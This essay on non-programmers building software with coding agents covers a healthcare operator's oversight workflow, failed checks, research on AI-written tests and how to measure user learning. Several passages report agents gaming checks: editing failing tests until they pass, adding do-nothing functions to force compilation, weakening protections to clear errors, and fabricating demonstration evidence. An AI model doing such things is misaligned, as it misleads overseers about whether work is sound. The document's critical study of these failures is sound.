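A coding agent starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, so the operator's agent began each one by rereading a rulebook, the current lists of tasks and known problems, and instructions for recurring jobs. Keeping rules in a file also preserves them when a long conversation is compressed.

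She then described the feature she wanted. The agent proposed an approach, and she approved or revised it before the agent wrote any code. The finished change had to pass the project's tests, and a second agent reviewed it in a fresh session. The change then went to staging, a private copy of the platform where she could try it. It went to production, the live system, only when she approved the release.

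For difficult decisions, she consulted the council of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and each gave her a recommendation with its reasons and risks. She could also order wider audits, in which newly started agents inspected larger parts of the system and its records for problems that ordinary reviews had missed.

After confirming a fault, she asked the agent to fix it, look for similar faults elsewhere and write down any lesson for later sessions. Suppose a reminder went out an hour late after the clocks changed. The agent would correct the reminder, search for other code that handles times the same way, add a test that uses a date when the clocks change, and propose a rule about storing times. She would then decide whether to add the rule to the rulebook.

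### What she delegated and what she kept

The agents did the programming and much of the technical review. The operator decided which lessons became lasting rules and which changes went live, but she did not need to watch everything the agents did in between. Mistakes in those two decisions can do lasting harm, because a bad rule misleads the agents in every later session and a bad release reaches the people who depend on the platform.

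She also used the system's design and file permissions to keep the agents from accessing production data. This is safer than telling an agent not to open patients' records, because permissions still work when the agent ignores or forgets an instruction. A non-expert can roughly test this limit by telling the agent to open a production file and checking that the attempt fails.

Ferris and Bonilla compare this shift away from reading code with the history of compilers. In the 1950s, the FORTRAN compiler began to generate machine instructions that programmers had previously written by hand. As checking every instruction became less practical, engineers turned to other checks, such as standard test programs, mathematical proofs, and comparing the results of one program run through several compilers. They acknowledge that the analogy is limited. A compiler translates a precisely written program,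 while a coding agent has to infer what the user meant and may also change the tests that judge its work.

The quality of the operator's approvals depended on the information she had. She could judge a new scheduling page by trying it in staging, but she relied on reports from other software for things she couldn't see, such as backups. The clearest failures involved these hidden properties.

### Four failures in the checks

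Several backup monitors checked that intermediate steps had happened, but did not establish that a usable backup existed. Such a monitor might confirm that the backup job had started and written a file, even if the file was empty. To check that the backup was usable, the monitor would have to do a trial restore, like the one suggested for the clinic's bookings.

One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. If an audit sends a message only when it finds a problem, no message could mean either that the system is healthy or that the audit has stopped. The remedy is to have the audit report every time it finishes, with a separate alarm that goes off when a report doesn't arrive.

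Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had produced a result. Suppose there are 100 checks, of which 88 pass, 2 fail and 10 never run. The report shows

88 ÷ (88 + 2) = 97.8%,

but only 88 ÷ 100 = 88% of the checks have confirmed anything good. The missing ten might all have passed or all have failed, so the true rate could be anywhere from 88% to 98%. The reported rate can even improve as the platform gets worse. If whatever broke the two failing checks also stops them from running, the report shows 88 ÷ 88 = 100%. Dividing by a fixed list of expected checks, and showing the missing ones separately, would prevent this.

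The most serious incident involved a monitor that could make repairs without approval. It misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly attempted an automatic repair, which disrupted operations. This could happen with a rule that restarts any job lasting more than 30 minutes, because a payroll run that needs 40 minutes would never finish. If the monitor had only alerted the operator, the false alarm would have taken her a few minutes to handle. She could let a monitor make repairs once it has identified failures correctly for a while, but it should still stop and alert her if its first attempt fails.

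### The test-oracle problem

Ferris and Bonilla connect these incidents to the test-oracle problem, which is that the output of many programs is hard to check. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) explains that the only way to know whether an output is right may be to do the same work again, by hand or by careful judgement.

A payroll test, for example, can run the program for an invented nurse who worked 46 hours and compare the result with the correct pay, but someone has to supply that figure. If the agent calculates it using the same wrong overtime rule that it built into the program, the test passes. The test would be much stronger if the practice's bookkeeper worked out the figure, which they could do without knowing any code.

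The problem also affects professionals. *The Foundation Cracks* (2025) studied bugs in the software libraries that developers use to run language models. In 25.9% of cases, the tests had run every faulty line but missed the bug because their checks for correct results were inadequate or wrong. A report that the tests "cover" all the code therefore shows only that the code ran during testing.

The operator tested her tests. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. She had failures recreated on purpose and confirmed that the corresponding checks caught them, much as the clinic manager removed an access check from a copy of her site. Programmers call this fault seeding. For her backup monitors, it would mean damaging a copy of a backup and seeing whether the monitor raises an alert. A monitor that checks only whether a file exists would not detect the damage.

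Mutation testing does the same thing on a large scale. A tool makes many small changes to a program, such as turning "less than" into "greater than", and counts how many of them the tests catch. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) applied this method to three widely used Python libraries in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*. The libraries' own tests caught 58.6% of the seeded faults they were run against in SciPy, 54.0% in Qiskit and 16.0% in pandas. Some of the changes didn't affect what the program does, so no test could have caught them. If we count only faults that either the existing tests or a test later written by a model could detect, the shares rise to about 78%, 74% and 21%. The researchers deliberately picked changes that the existing tests did not fully cover, so the tests probably do better elsewhere. Even so, they missed many simple faults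 in libraries maintained by expert developers.

Fault seeding has limits for a non-expert. The operator could recreate only failures that she or her agents had thought of. A successful trial also shows only that the check worked that day, so it would not have revealed an audit that stopped running a month later.

### Tests written by the agent that wrote the code

A coding agent usually writes the tests as well as the program. If it looks at faulty code to decide what the program should do, it may copy the fault into the test.

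Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, measured how incorrect code affects the tests that eleven models write. When the models received a task description and correct code, 73.9% of their tests were right, compared with 47.1% when the code was incorrect. With the description alone, about 72% were right. So when the code may be wrong, it is better to give the model only the description.

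The researchers also tried real projects, where models found 13.5% of bugs when they saw the corrected code and 7.1% when they saw the faulty code. This gap calls for some caution because it comes from only 41 of the 993 tasks. On most of the others, the models wrote no correct tests. The gap also depends on a strict measure that gives credit only if every test in a set is right. When the researchers counted correct tests individually, the figures were 35.3% and 31.0%. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3, are now old.

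Newer models still have the problem. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty solutions to short Python tasks and had five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write tests for them. In some sessions, the faulty program appeared as the model's own earlier answer, much as it would when a vibe coder asks for a program and then for tests. Tests written this way detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a fresh session from the task description alone.

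Giving the models the description alongside the code raised detection by an average of only 1.9 percentage points over the code alone, so they seem to have relied mainly on the code. Asking them to reason step by step did not close the gap either. The tests ran more than 92% of the program's lines in all but one combination of model and method, so a coverage report would not have shown the difference. Konstantinou and colleagues chose faults that were hard to trigger, and even the better method missed three quarters of them. Cruder faults would be easier to catch.

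A bad test can also make a fault harder to remove later. In the experiment on the three Python libraries, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote tests for changes that contained a seeded fault. Between 8% and 17% of its tests locked the fault in, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct version. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. Most of the rest gave the same result on both versions. In one case, the seeded fault made a function fail with its default settings, and the new test recorded that failure as the correct behaviour.

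Test-writing tools make this worse by keeping only tests that pass on the current code. A test that reveals a fault fails on that code, so the tool rewrites or discards it. Charoosaei and colleagues tracked tests that treated faulty behavior as correct, and 83% to 91% of them still did so after later changes to the libraries. The faults were artificial and the model was small, so the exact rates may not apply to other projects, but the mechanism is still a concern for non-experts. When someone finally fixes the fault, the test fails, and the fix appears to have broken something. An owner who then asks the agent to make all the tests pass may get the fault back.

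Some evidence suggests that models can write reasonable tests from plain requirements. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) had five models write pass-or-fail checks for ten real bugs, and the checks agreed more with the requirement than with what the software did. The clinic manager could give a fresh session the requirements document, without the code, and ask for tests before the building agent starts work. She could also ask for the expected results in ordinary words, such as "a cancellation 23 hours before the appointment is refused", and correct any that do not match the clinic's rules.

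The operator's habit of adding a test after a confirmed failure has a similar advantage. By then she knew what had gone wrong, so she did not have to rely on the code for the test's expected result.

### How much the case shows

Ferris and Bonilla compared the checks the operator had accumulated with four outside references: a list of the main security risks in web applications, a similar list for the interfaces that connect programs, a list of 25 dangerous software weaknesses, and the relevant parts of the US rule on protecting electronic health information. Nobody had consulted these references while building up the checks. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items in the references, or 82.1%.

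This is a good result for someone who learned mostly from her own failures, and it suggests that her tests were not a random collection. It is less surprising given that all four references are public and the models had probably seen them in training. An agent could therefore suggest the standard checks even if the operator had never read the standards.

The count is also weak evidence of whether the platform was secure. An item counts as covered if a check addresses it, but several of her backup monitors did not establish that any backup was usable. The 15 uncovered items matter too, since one missing access check can expose every record. Ferris and Bonilla report no attempt by an outside tester to break in, and they did not assess whether the platform complied with health-privacy law.

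The study covered one operator and one platform, with no similar platform run in a simpler way for comparison, so it can't show that her workflow reduced the number of faults. The building agent, the reviewers and the auditors all used Claude models, which may share blind spots, and only the council used other companies' models. The operator created both the platform and the process for overseeing it, so her account may be too favourable. The researchers tried to correct for this by concentrating on concrete failures in the records, but the records contain only failures that somebody noticed.

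The case is therefore much better evidence about failure than about success. One example is enough to prove that a monitor can report a healthy backup when none may exist, but it would take many more to show that a non-expert who works this way usually ends up with sound software.

### Other software run by non-programmers

Some vibe-coded software probably doesn't need such apparatus. In Techdirt's *How I Built A Task Management Tool For Almost Nothing*, a writer with no coding skills describes building a personal task manager and reports that it works almost exactly as intended. The writer is the only user and knows what the tool should do, so they can see most of what matters, and a serious fault might erase a to-do list.

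The same approach can be disastrous with patients' records. In *An AI Vibe Coding Horror Story*, Brunner (2026) describes a medical appointment where someone at the practice mentioned a video about how easy it is to build software with AI. After seeing it, that person had used a coding agent to build a patient management system, imported all the existing patient data and published the system on the internet. The newsletter article *Vibe Coding doesn't democratize software engineering* reports that Brunner, a Swiss developer, needed about thirty minutes to gain full read and write access to every patient's record.

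The database had no access control. All the security rules ran in the visitor's browser, so anyone could bypass them by sending a request straight to the database. The application also sent recordings of appointments to two AI services for automatic summaries. The application may have looked like a success to the person who built it, because it displayed the records and produced the summaries.

Both this person and the operator in the case study relied on a coding agent to build healthcare software. They differed in what they did between getting a first working version and using real data. A reviewing agent in a fresh session would probably have noticed a database with no access control, which is a much cruder fault than a single missing check. Testing the system with invented patients first would have limited the damage if the reviewer had missed it. Neither step requires programming knowledge,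 but the builder would have had to know that they were worth taking.

Such exposures seem to be fairly common. The security firm Red Access told Axios it had found 380,000 publicly accessible items built with four companies' tools, including about 5,000 that contained sensitive corporate data (*AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data*, 2026). That is about 1.3%, but the figure understates the risk for software that holds private records, because owners may have meant to publish many of the other items.

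*When Vibe Coding Meets a Real Developer* (Schwab, 2026) describes three applications that clients who were not developers had built with AI tools and were about to launch. The features worked, but the tests offered almost no protection. One client had no tests. Another had a small set that had been failing for so long in one environment that someone switched off the automatic check to get a release out. The third had tests only for the parts that were easiest to test, which had never broken. In one application, any logged-in user could perform actions meant for administrators. People whose software works have little reason to hire a consultant, so these cases don't show how common the problems are.

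One of the clients, who had programmed decades earlier, kept dozens of files describing how the application should behave and gave them to Claude in every conversation. Over months, the files began to contradict each other because he added new decisions without removing the old ones. Some features stopped working, and he had no tests to detect the failures. The operator's rulebook could develop the same contradictions. She approves each new rule, which offers some protection if she also removes the rules it replaces.

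Schwab had the client delete the files and replace them with tests of what the application actually did. Development became stable because Claude now had something definite to check its work against. Copying this approach is risky for a non-expert, because a test of what the software currently does will also preserve any fault in that behavior. When Schwab reviewed the applications, he found a calculation of more than 300 lines that gave wrong results in unusual cases. If an agent had written tests from that code, it might have recorded those results as correct.

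## How much the user's own skill still matters

The person in Brunner's story who put every patient's record online could not read code. They also didn't know that a database needs access rules, or that a new system should first be tested on invented patient records. The operator of the healthcare platform had picked up this kind of knowledge without learning to program.

The case for a demanding answer goes like this:

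1. Some faults that ordinary use does not reveal do serious harm.
2. Finding those faults takes knowledge of software.
3. An AI cannot reliably supply that knowledge to someone who lacks it.
4. So the person overseeing the software must already have it.

Each step in this argument is partly right, but the last one goes further than the others support. If every step were fully right, no amount of dialogue, cross-checking or justification would get the clinic manager to a site she could vouch for.

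### Personal tools and software for other people

Hidden faults matter much more in some programs than in others. Willison thinks it is fine to vibe code a personal tool if its bugs can harm only its owner, but "grossly irresponsible" to vibe code software for other people, because it puts their information at risk. By this rule, the writer with the home-made task manager is acting responsibly, but the clinic manager is not.

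A non-expert can apply the rule without knowing anything about code, but it misclassifies some programs. The insulin app has only one user, but if a record vanished, she might give her cat a second dose. A public page listing the clinic's opening hours is for other people, but it contains almost nothing to steal. It is probably better to ask what the worst fault could do, and whether anyone would notice in time to stop it.

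### What it takes to find a fault

Anthropic designed an experiment on coding skills on the premise that debugging is crucial for detecting when AI-written code is wrong, and that code reading lets people verify code before they use it. This premise is not a finding of the experiment, but it fits the audit by Deng and colleagues, which traced 63% of the vulnerabilities to something the user or the agent failed to recognise.

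Still, finding a fault takes several kinds of knowledge about software. Someone has to think of the fault, set up a situation that would expose it, and recognise the bad result. Thinking of the test with two invented patients takes some security knowledge, but the manager could carry it out with half a page of instructions. She may even judge the result better than an engineer would, because she knows who is allowed to see what. Password faults are harder for her to find, since recognising a bad result also takes knowledge of software. Duplicated code is harder still, because nothing she could do with the site would expose it.

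So the knowledge required varies a lot from fault to fault, and some faults require far less than the ability to program. A few recent studies suggest how much skill contributes in practice.

### What predicted success in Zurich

*Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) tested whether knowing computer science helps when nobody can see the code. The participants were 100 students from ETH Zurich and the University of Zurich. Each student tried out sample web applications, then had to get an AI agent to copy one or add features to it. Two of the three tasks used everyday programs, such as a meal planner, drawn from proposals by eight experts. The third used a toy program with meaningless labels, so that the model could not infer its purpose. Students received no written specification, because they could have pasted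 it into the chat.

The researchers built a platform with a chat box on the left and the running application on the right, much like Replit or Lovable. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the code, which the platform hid completely, blurring the text even while the model was producing it. A banner on the sample application told students about features they hadn't tried yet, so the test would measure their skill at vibe coding rather than how thoroughly they explored. One of the researchers scored each feature of the results on a four-level scale without knowing whose work it was.

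Students took three other tests. The computer science test had 12 questions in pseudocode, an informal notation not tied to any programming language. Students had to define terms, follow what a program does and complete unfinished programs. For the writing test, they explained a technical concept from their studies to an educated non-expert in 300 to 450 words. The general reasoning test had 16 puzzles.

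Computer science had the strongest correlation with vibe coding scores, at 0.39, followed by reasoning at 0.35 and writing at 0.29. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.) People who reason well might do better at everything, so the researchers controlled for reasoning. The correlation for computer science then fell to 0.28 but remained statistically significant. The correlation for writing fell to 0.19, which could be due to chance.

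These effects are modest. Computer science and writing together accounted for about 21% of the differences in students' scores, with computer science adding roughly twice as much as writing. A student around the top sixth in computer science would be predicted to score about 7 points higher out of 100 than an average computer science student who writes equally well. The average score on the tasks was 45.

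The students who did well in computer science could not have read the code, so if their knowledge helped, it must have helped in some other way. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that they may have been better at breaking a problem into parts, or had more precise words for what they wanted. Extra practice with AI doesn't seem to explain it, because students who used language models more often scored somewhat lower at vibe coding, and no better or worse in computer science. The role of writing is a little clearer. An expert who had not seen the students' other results graded their prompts, and students who wrote better prompts tended to build better applications (a correlation of 0.48).

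These results concern a fairly easy version of the specification gap, because the students had a working example of what they were supposed to ask for. The applications were single web pages with no server behind them, so there were no stored passwords or backups to get wrong, and the grader checked only how the features behaved. Every student had completed an introductory computer science course, so nobody in the study knew as little as the clinic manager. I expect skill to matter more for hidden properties than for visible ones, but this experiment can't show that. It also can't show that taking a computer science course would make someone better at vibe coding.

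### What non-developers, novices and professionals check

*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, split evenly among self-described non-developers, novices and professional developers. The three groups had much the same opinion of AI-written code. They tended to agree that it is useful for quick prototypes but often flawed, and that it can look right when it isn't.

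They also answered similarly about several of their checking habits and differed mainly in what they do when something breaks. The table shows median answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Habit | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests or reviews the code carefully before using it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Usually runs the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
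| Trusts code without fully understanding it | 3.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Prompts again after an error instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Sometimes gives up on debugging because the code makes no sense to them | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Only the last two rows show statistically significant differences. In a separate question, respondents reported how often they check AI-written code before using it. About 45% of professionals said always, and about 45% of novices said often. The only respondents who said never were non-developers.

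When non-developers say they test or review code as carefully as professionals do, they probably mean something different, such as trying the program out. Fawzy and colleagues see a possible "perception–action gap", in which many people know that AI code has problems but their ability to do anything about them depends on experience. The clinic manager may know that AI-written code is often flawed and have no idea where to look. Like most non-developers, she may report an error and ask for a fix. This often works, but it also gives the agent a chance to clear the error by weakening a protection, as Deng and colleagues found.

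Practice seems to matter more than what people call themselves. The group labels no longer predicted people's habits once the analysis accounted for how long and how heavily they had used vibe coding, and how many hours a week they coded without it. Each step up the scale of unaided coding hours raised the odds of more frequent checking by 15% and lowered the odds of prompting again by about the same amount. However, none of these factors predicted giving up on debugging. The labels are also hard to separate from practice, since 46% of non-developers never coded without AI.

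The survey relies on self-reports, and nobody inspected the respondents' software, so it can't show which faults each group missed. Professionals who always check may still miss many faults. The programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment could read every line they were shown, but recognised only about half of the faulty assertions.

### How professionals keep control

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers work with coding agents and surveyed 99 others. Eleven of the 13 were building something new, and all of them either wrote the plan themselves or revised one the agent had drafted. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. The typical request covered about two steps.

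Nine developers worked within their own field and carefully reviewed every change. When they found something wrong, some told the agent to fix it and others edited the code themselves. One developer thought editing it himself saved time because he didn't have to explain the problem again later.

Three others, who worked on unfamiliar tasks, come closest to the clinic manager's position. They let the agent lead and didn't necessarily read its code, but they watched its decisions and results with suspicion. Two of them refused to let it install more software packages. Another sorted out faulty code with a debugger, a tool that pauses a running program so that a programmer can inspect it. They knew enough about software in general to notice when the agent was doing something it shouldn't.

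The manager could copy some of these habits. She can ask for a plan first, request one small change at a time, try each change before asking for the next, and have the agent save a version she can go back to. Some evidence suggests that small steps help. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) observed 19 professionals using an agent on 33 unsolved issues in projects they had already contributed to. The professionals resolved about half the issues, and those who tackled an issue in stages did better than those who handed it over whole. The size of the benefit is unclear because the agent ran on a model from 2024 and the difficulty of an issue may have affected which approach people chose.

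Other habits depend on expertise. The manager can't review a line-by-line comparison of old and new code, use a debugger effectively, or tell a needless package from a necessary one. She can read a plan, but she would approve one that left out access control if she had never heard of it. In the study by Huang and colleagues, 11 of the 13 developers and 65 of the 99 survey respondents said their expertise was critical to using agents well. Experts might be expected to say so, and the researchers did not grade the finished software or include non-experts for comparison.

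One result in the survey favours the manager. Fifteen respondents said agents were unsuited to business logic or tasks that require knowledge of a particular field, and only two said they were suited to them. In a clinic, the manager has that knowledge, and a hired programmer would have to ask her, for example, whether a parent may cancel a teenager's appointment.

Professionals may also lose their advantage. Willison no longer reviews every line of code. For *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 users of coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. The most common worry, mentioned by 13 of them, was subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 worried about losing their understanding of their own code.

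### Whether the AI can supply what the user lacks

A coding agent can draw on far more security knowledge than the clinic manager has, and it sometimes applies that knowledge without being asked. The interviewing model in Zhou and colleagues' study specified encrypted passwords and daily backups for a university website, although its printed questions were about neither. The healthcare operator's checks covered 82% of the items in standards that nobody had consulted. But agents don't do this reliably, and the manager can't tell which items are missing in a given case.

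Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that agents should do more to make their work checkable. They think research has concentrated too much on what agents can do alone and has neglected the people who have to supervise them. They define verifiability as how well a user's verdicts agree with the correct ones:

V = E[A(s, y)]

Here s is the user's verdict on a piece of work, y is the correct verdict, A measures how well the two agree, and E takes the average over many pieces of work. This definition doesn't require the user to read code. The same person can score badly when shown a thousand changed lines and well when shown something she understands, so an agent can improve the score by presenting better evidence. A has to be chosen carefully, though. Accuracy, the paper's suggested example, gives a high score to a user who approves everything if most of the work is sound.

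The evidence should suit the task and the person. Wang and colleagues suggest a visual preview for a web page, and a short document for a program that processes data, explaining the main steps, such as what happened to missing values. They are wary of using tests as the default, because if the agent writes both the code and the tests, the user has to check both.

A preview of the clinic's site would show the manager the layout, which she could already judge. More suitable evidence would be two ready-made patient accounts, with an invitation to try opening one patient's record from the other's account. She would then no longer need most of the knowledge required to set up the test. But an agent that had overlooked access control would not offer this test, and evidence well suited to a human viewer can be fabricated, as Codex's demonstration for Luu was. It would help if someone other than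 the agent, perhaps the company that hosts the site, decided which evidence every site with private records must provide. The position paper reports no experiment on whether such evidence improves people's verdicts. It also leaves open how to judge the evidence itself and how much of it a user can take in before her judgement suffers.

### Why almost nobody reads what a compiler produces

Trusting code without reading it has a good precedent. Hardly anyone now reads the machine instructions that compilers produce, because engineers came to rely on the other checks that Ferris and Bonilla describe. A verified compiler comes with a proof that its machine code does what the original program says. On this view, reading the agent's Python or JavaScript is just a habit that people will also drop. Wang and colleagues make a milder version of the point. They describe code as the language people use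 to communicate with machines, which has already moved from assembly to C to Python and may move on to natural language.

The precedent does show that reading code is only one way to come to trust it, and may not be the best way for a very large program. Sumner's port of Bun is probably the closest that coding agents have come to the work of a compiler. The old program defined exactly what the new one should do, and a large test suite existed before the agents started. Under those conditions, it was reasonable to rely on tests for code that nobody had read, although 19 things still broke.

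The clinic's site had no old program to copy. A compiler receives a precise program, but the manager's agent received only a few sentences and had to guess the rest. Nobody can prove that the site correctly lets patients "see their appointments" until someone decides whether a parent counts as the patient. Even a verified compiler's proof covers only the translation, so the programmer, who can read the original program, is still responsible for it.

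Agents can also interfere with the evidence used to judge their work. A coding agent can edit a failing test until it passes or, when told to make everything compile, add functions that do nothing, as happened in the Bun port. A compiler cannot rewrite the programs engineers use to test it. Thousands of people also use the same compiler, so when one of them finds a fault, everyone gets the repair. There is only one copy of the clinic's site, so the first person to find a serious fault in it may be a thief.

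The manager can partly fix this by having a fresh session write tests from requirements she has approved, and keeping them where the building agent has no permission to change them. That would give her something closer to a compiler's independent test suite, though it wouldn't help with requirements she forgot to include.

### The knowledge can belong to someone else

Willison compares code he hasn't read to work from another team in a large company. If that team gives him a service that resizes images, he reads the instructions, tries it on some images and starts building on it. He looks at the code only if something goes wrong. This is sensible because the people on the other team understood what they built and have to answer for it. When a non-expert accepts an agent's work, there may be nobody who understands it and has to answer for it.

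Finding hidden faults may take knowledge that an AI can't reliably supply, but someone other than the user can have that knowledge, so the argument for the demanding answer goes too far. The clinic could buy its booking system from a company whose engineers use coding agents and review the results. The commentator Matthew Yglesias, whom Willison quotes, came to prefer this after five months of trying to build things himself. Willison agrees and compares it to hiring a plumber. Or the manager could build the site with her agent and pay a security tester to attack it before any real patient uses it.

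She would still need to recognise that the site needs a tester, which she can do by asking what the worst fault could do. She would also need to know when to call the tester back, because the agent may rewrite part of the site the following week. A change to how people log in, who can see which records, or where the backups go should wait for another inspection, but a new colour for the booking page can go live without one.

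## How researchers test whether the user has learned

The clinic manager could rely on a paid security tester for years without learning anything about software. Researchers would need to test her directly to find out whether she had learned.

### Why a finished program is not evidence of learning

Psychologists distinguished learning from performance long before AI. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as relatively permanent changes in knowledge or behaviour that support long-term retention and transfer. Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or immediately afterwards. Retention means keeping knowledge and skills over weeks, months or years (Pan and Bjork, 2020), and transfer means applying them in situations that differ from the training.

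Learning can happen without any change in performance. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a 1930 experiment in which rats entered a maze every day for 17 days. One group always found food at the end and another never did. A third group found none until day 11, and before that made as many errors as the group that never found food. Once the food appeared, their errors soon fell to about the level of the rats that had always found it, so they must have been learning the maze all along.

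Performance can also improve with little learning. Practising the same thing over and over usually helps people do better during the session, but spreading the practice out usually helps them remember more later. People often take good performance in practice as a sign that they have learned, so they may prefer the method that teaches them less.

When a coding agent writes the program, the result does not even show the user's own performance. The clinic manager could end up with the same booking page whether she asked about every step or just pasted in error messages. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) likewise argues that two programmers can produce identical work with AI while one uses it to support practice and the other uses it to avoid practice.

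Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, puts the distinction in symbols. Y is what someone produces with the AI, and K₀ and K₁ are their abilities without it, before and after a period of use. Learning is the change

ΔK = K₁ − K₀.

Someone who scores 40% on a test without AI, builds a perfect website with an agent, and then scores 40% on an equally hard test has a high Y and a ΔK of zero. A final score of 70% would also mean little without a starting score to compare it with.

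### What a user might learn

A vibe coder might gain code comprehension, which is an understanding of their own program, or transferable skill, which they can apply to other programs. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) also draw this distinction in *(Im)Paired Programming*. The clinic manager might know exactly how her site handles late cancellations but be unable to write a rule for anything else.

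She might also learn where her knowledge stops, which would help her decide when to call in the tester.

Tests seldom cover skill at supervising agents, such as noticing a bad plan or choosing which claims to check. According to *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), engineers who use AI are learning fewer programming languages, or learning them more superficially, while getting better at designing software and directing agents. A test taken without the agent would miss this improvement. A better test would ask users to judge an agent's new work, some of it sound and some faulty.

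### One short program, nine tests

Suppose the agent wrote this function, a named piece of a program, to set the clinic's cancellation fee in dollars:

```
def fee(hours_left, missed_before):
    if hours_left >= 24:
        return 0
    if missed_before > 0:
        return 20
    return 10
```

The computer runs the function from the top and stops at the first "return" it reaches. Patients who cancel at least 24 hours ahead pay nothing. The rest pay $20 if they have missed an appointment before and $10 if they haven't. Researchers could test a user's knowledge of this function in at least nine ways.

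| Test | Sample item | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling the code | With the code hidden: does it contain `hours_left >= 24` or `24 <= hours_left`? | The first |
| Tracing the output | What does `fee(10, 2)` return? | 20 |
| Stating the purpose | What is this function for? | Charging for late cancellations, with a higher fee for patients who have missed appointments |
| Predicting the effect of a change | What happens if the two "if" checks swap places? | Patients who have missed an appointment pay $20 however early they cancel |
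| Finding a fault | Find the mistake in a copy that has `>` where the original has `>=` | Patients who cancel exactly 24 hours ahead now pay a fee |
| Extension task | Without an agent, waive the fee if the clinic moved the appointment | A working change |
| New task without AI | Write a function for a shop's delivery charge: free from $50, otherwise $12 abroad and $6 at home | A working function |
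| Retention test | Answer new tracing and change questions a week later | Depends on the questions |
| Self-report | From 1 to 7, how well do you understand how the site sets the fee? | No right answer |

*40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) surveyed 95 experiments published between 1979 and 2019. Participants answered comprehension questions in 33 of them, worked out a program's output in 26 and summarised code in 22. Seven experiments tested recall, seven had people find a bug, and three had them extend code. Most of the 95 did not define comprehension clearly, so its meaning depended largely on the test used. Only one experiment asked participants to bring code they had written themselves. A vibe coder's program isn't quite like code participants wrote or code they were given, since it belongs to the user but an agent wrote it.

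Recall questions are easy to mark and show whether the user noticed what the code looked like. But Wyrich and colleagues point out that people can recite code without understanding it, or understand it without remembering the exact lines. The two options in the sample item do the same thing, so someone who knew the clinic's rule could still pick the wrong one.

Tracing shows that the user can follow the program's instructions for one set of inputs, but they could answer "20" without knowing that the number is a fee. They could also work out the function's purpose from its name, or from using the site, without understanding any of the code. A question about a change is harder to answer without understanding the code, because the user has probably never seen the changed program run. They have to reason about how the order of the checks affects the result.

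Fault-finding tasks resemble an overseer's work, but telling people that the code contains a fault gives them a clue they wouldn't normally have. Extension tasks are also realistic, but Wyrich and colleagues warn that fixing or extending code takes problem-solving as well as comprehension. A good programmer might be able to extend code they barely understand, and a novice who understands the fee rule might be unable to write the new line.

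The delivery-charge task has the same structure as the fee function but a different subject. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used matching tasks of this kind, done without AI, to measure learning. Success shows that users can apply a skill to a similar problem, though perhaps not to a very different one, and it does not show whether they know their own program. Self-reports and retention tests also have limits. A retention test shows what users have retained, but if it only asks them to recall code, it shows only that they still remember the code.

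### Why people overrate their understanding

People often think they can explain how something works until they try. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question about how each one worked, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

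Participants rated their understanding lower after writing the explanations than before. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, likewise write that adults recognise they have overestimated their understanding when they have to explain something.

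One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. As *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out, "How does this work?" can mean either. The clinic manager can book, cancel and waive a fee, so she might honestly rate her understanding 6 out of 7. AI may make the illusion worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know things they could easily get from a search engine or an AI.

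Researchers can reduce this problem by asking for an explanation before the rating. They could have the manager write down, step by step, how the site decides what a patient pays. But a lower rating afterwards would not prove she had found a gap in her knowledge of the fee. Meyers and colleagues (2023) found in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also lowers people's ratings of their own understanding, so explaining anything difficult may simply make people more modest.

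It is more informative to ask people to predict their score on a test and then give them the test:

overconfidence = predicted score − actual score.

Someone who predicts a score of 80% on a test and gets 50% is overconfident by 30 points. Kazemitabaar and colleagues similarly compared how well novices thought they could write code without AI with how well they did. This comparison measures only whether people know their limits, since someone who predicts 10% and scores 10% is not overconfident but has very little skill.

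### Two users who change places

Suppose two users, Nadia and Omar, each build a booking site. Nadia lets her agent do nearly everything but skims the code and has a good memory. Omar asks his agent to explain each part, works through examples by hand, and runs out of time before finishing his site. The table gives their scores as percentages.

| Measure | Nadia | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Finished program | 100 | 80 |
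| Recalling the code | 90 | 50 |
| Tracing the output | 60 | 80 |
| Stating the purpose | 80 | 80 |
| Predicting the effect of a change | 50 | 75 |
| Finding a fault | 40 | 60 |
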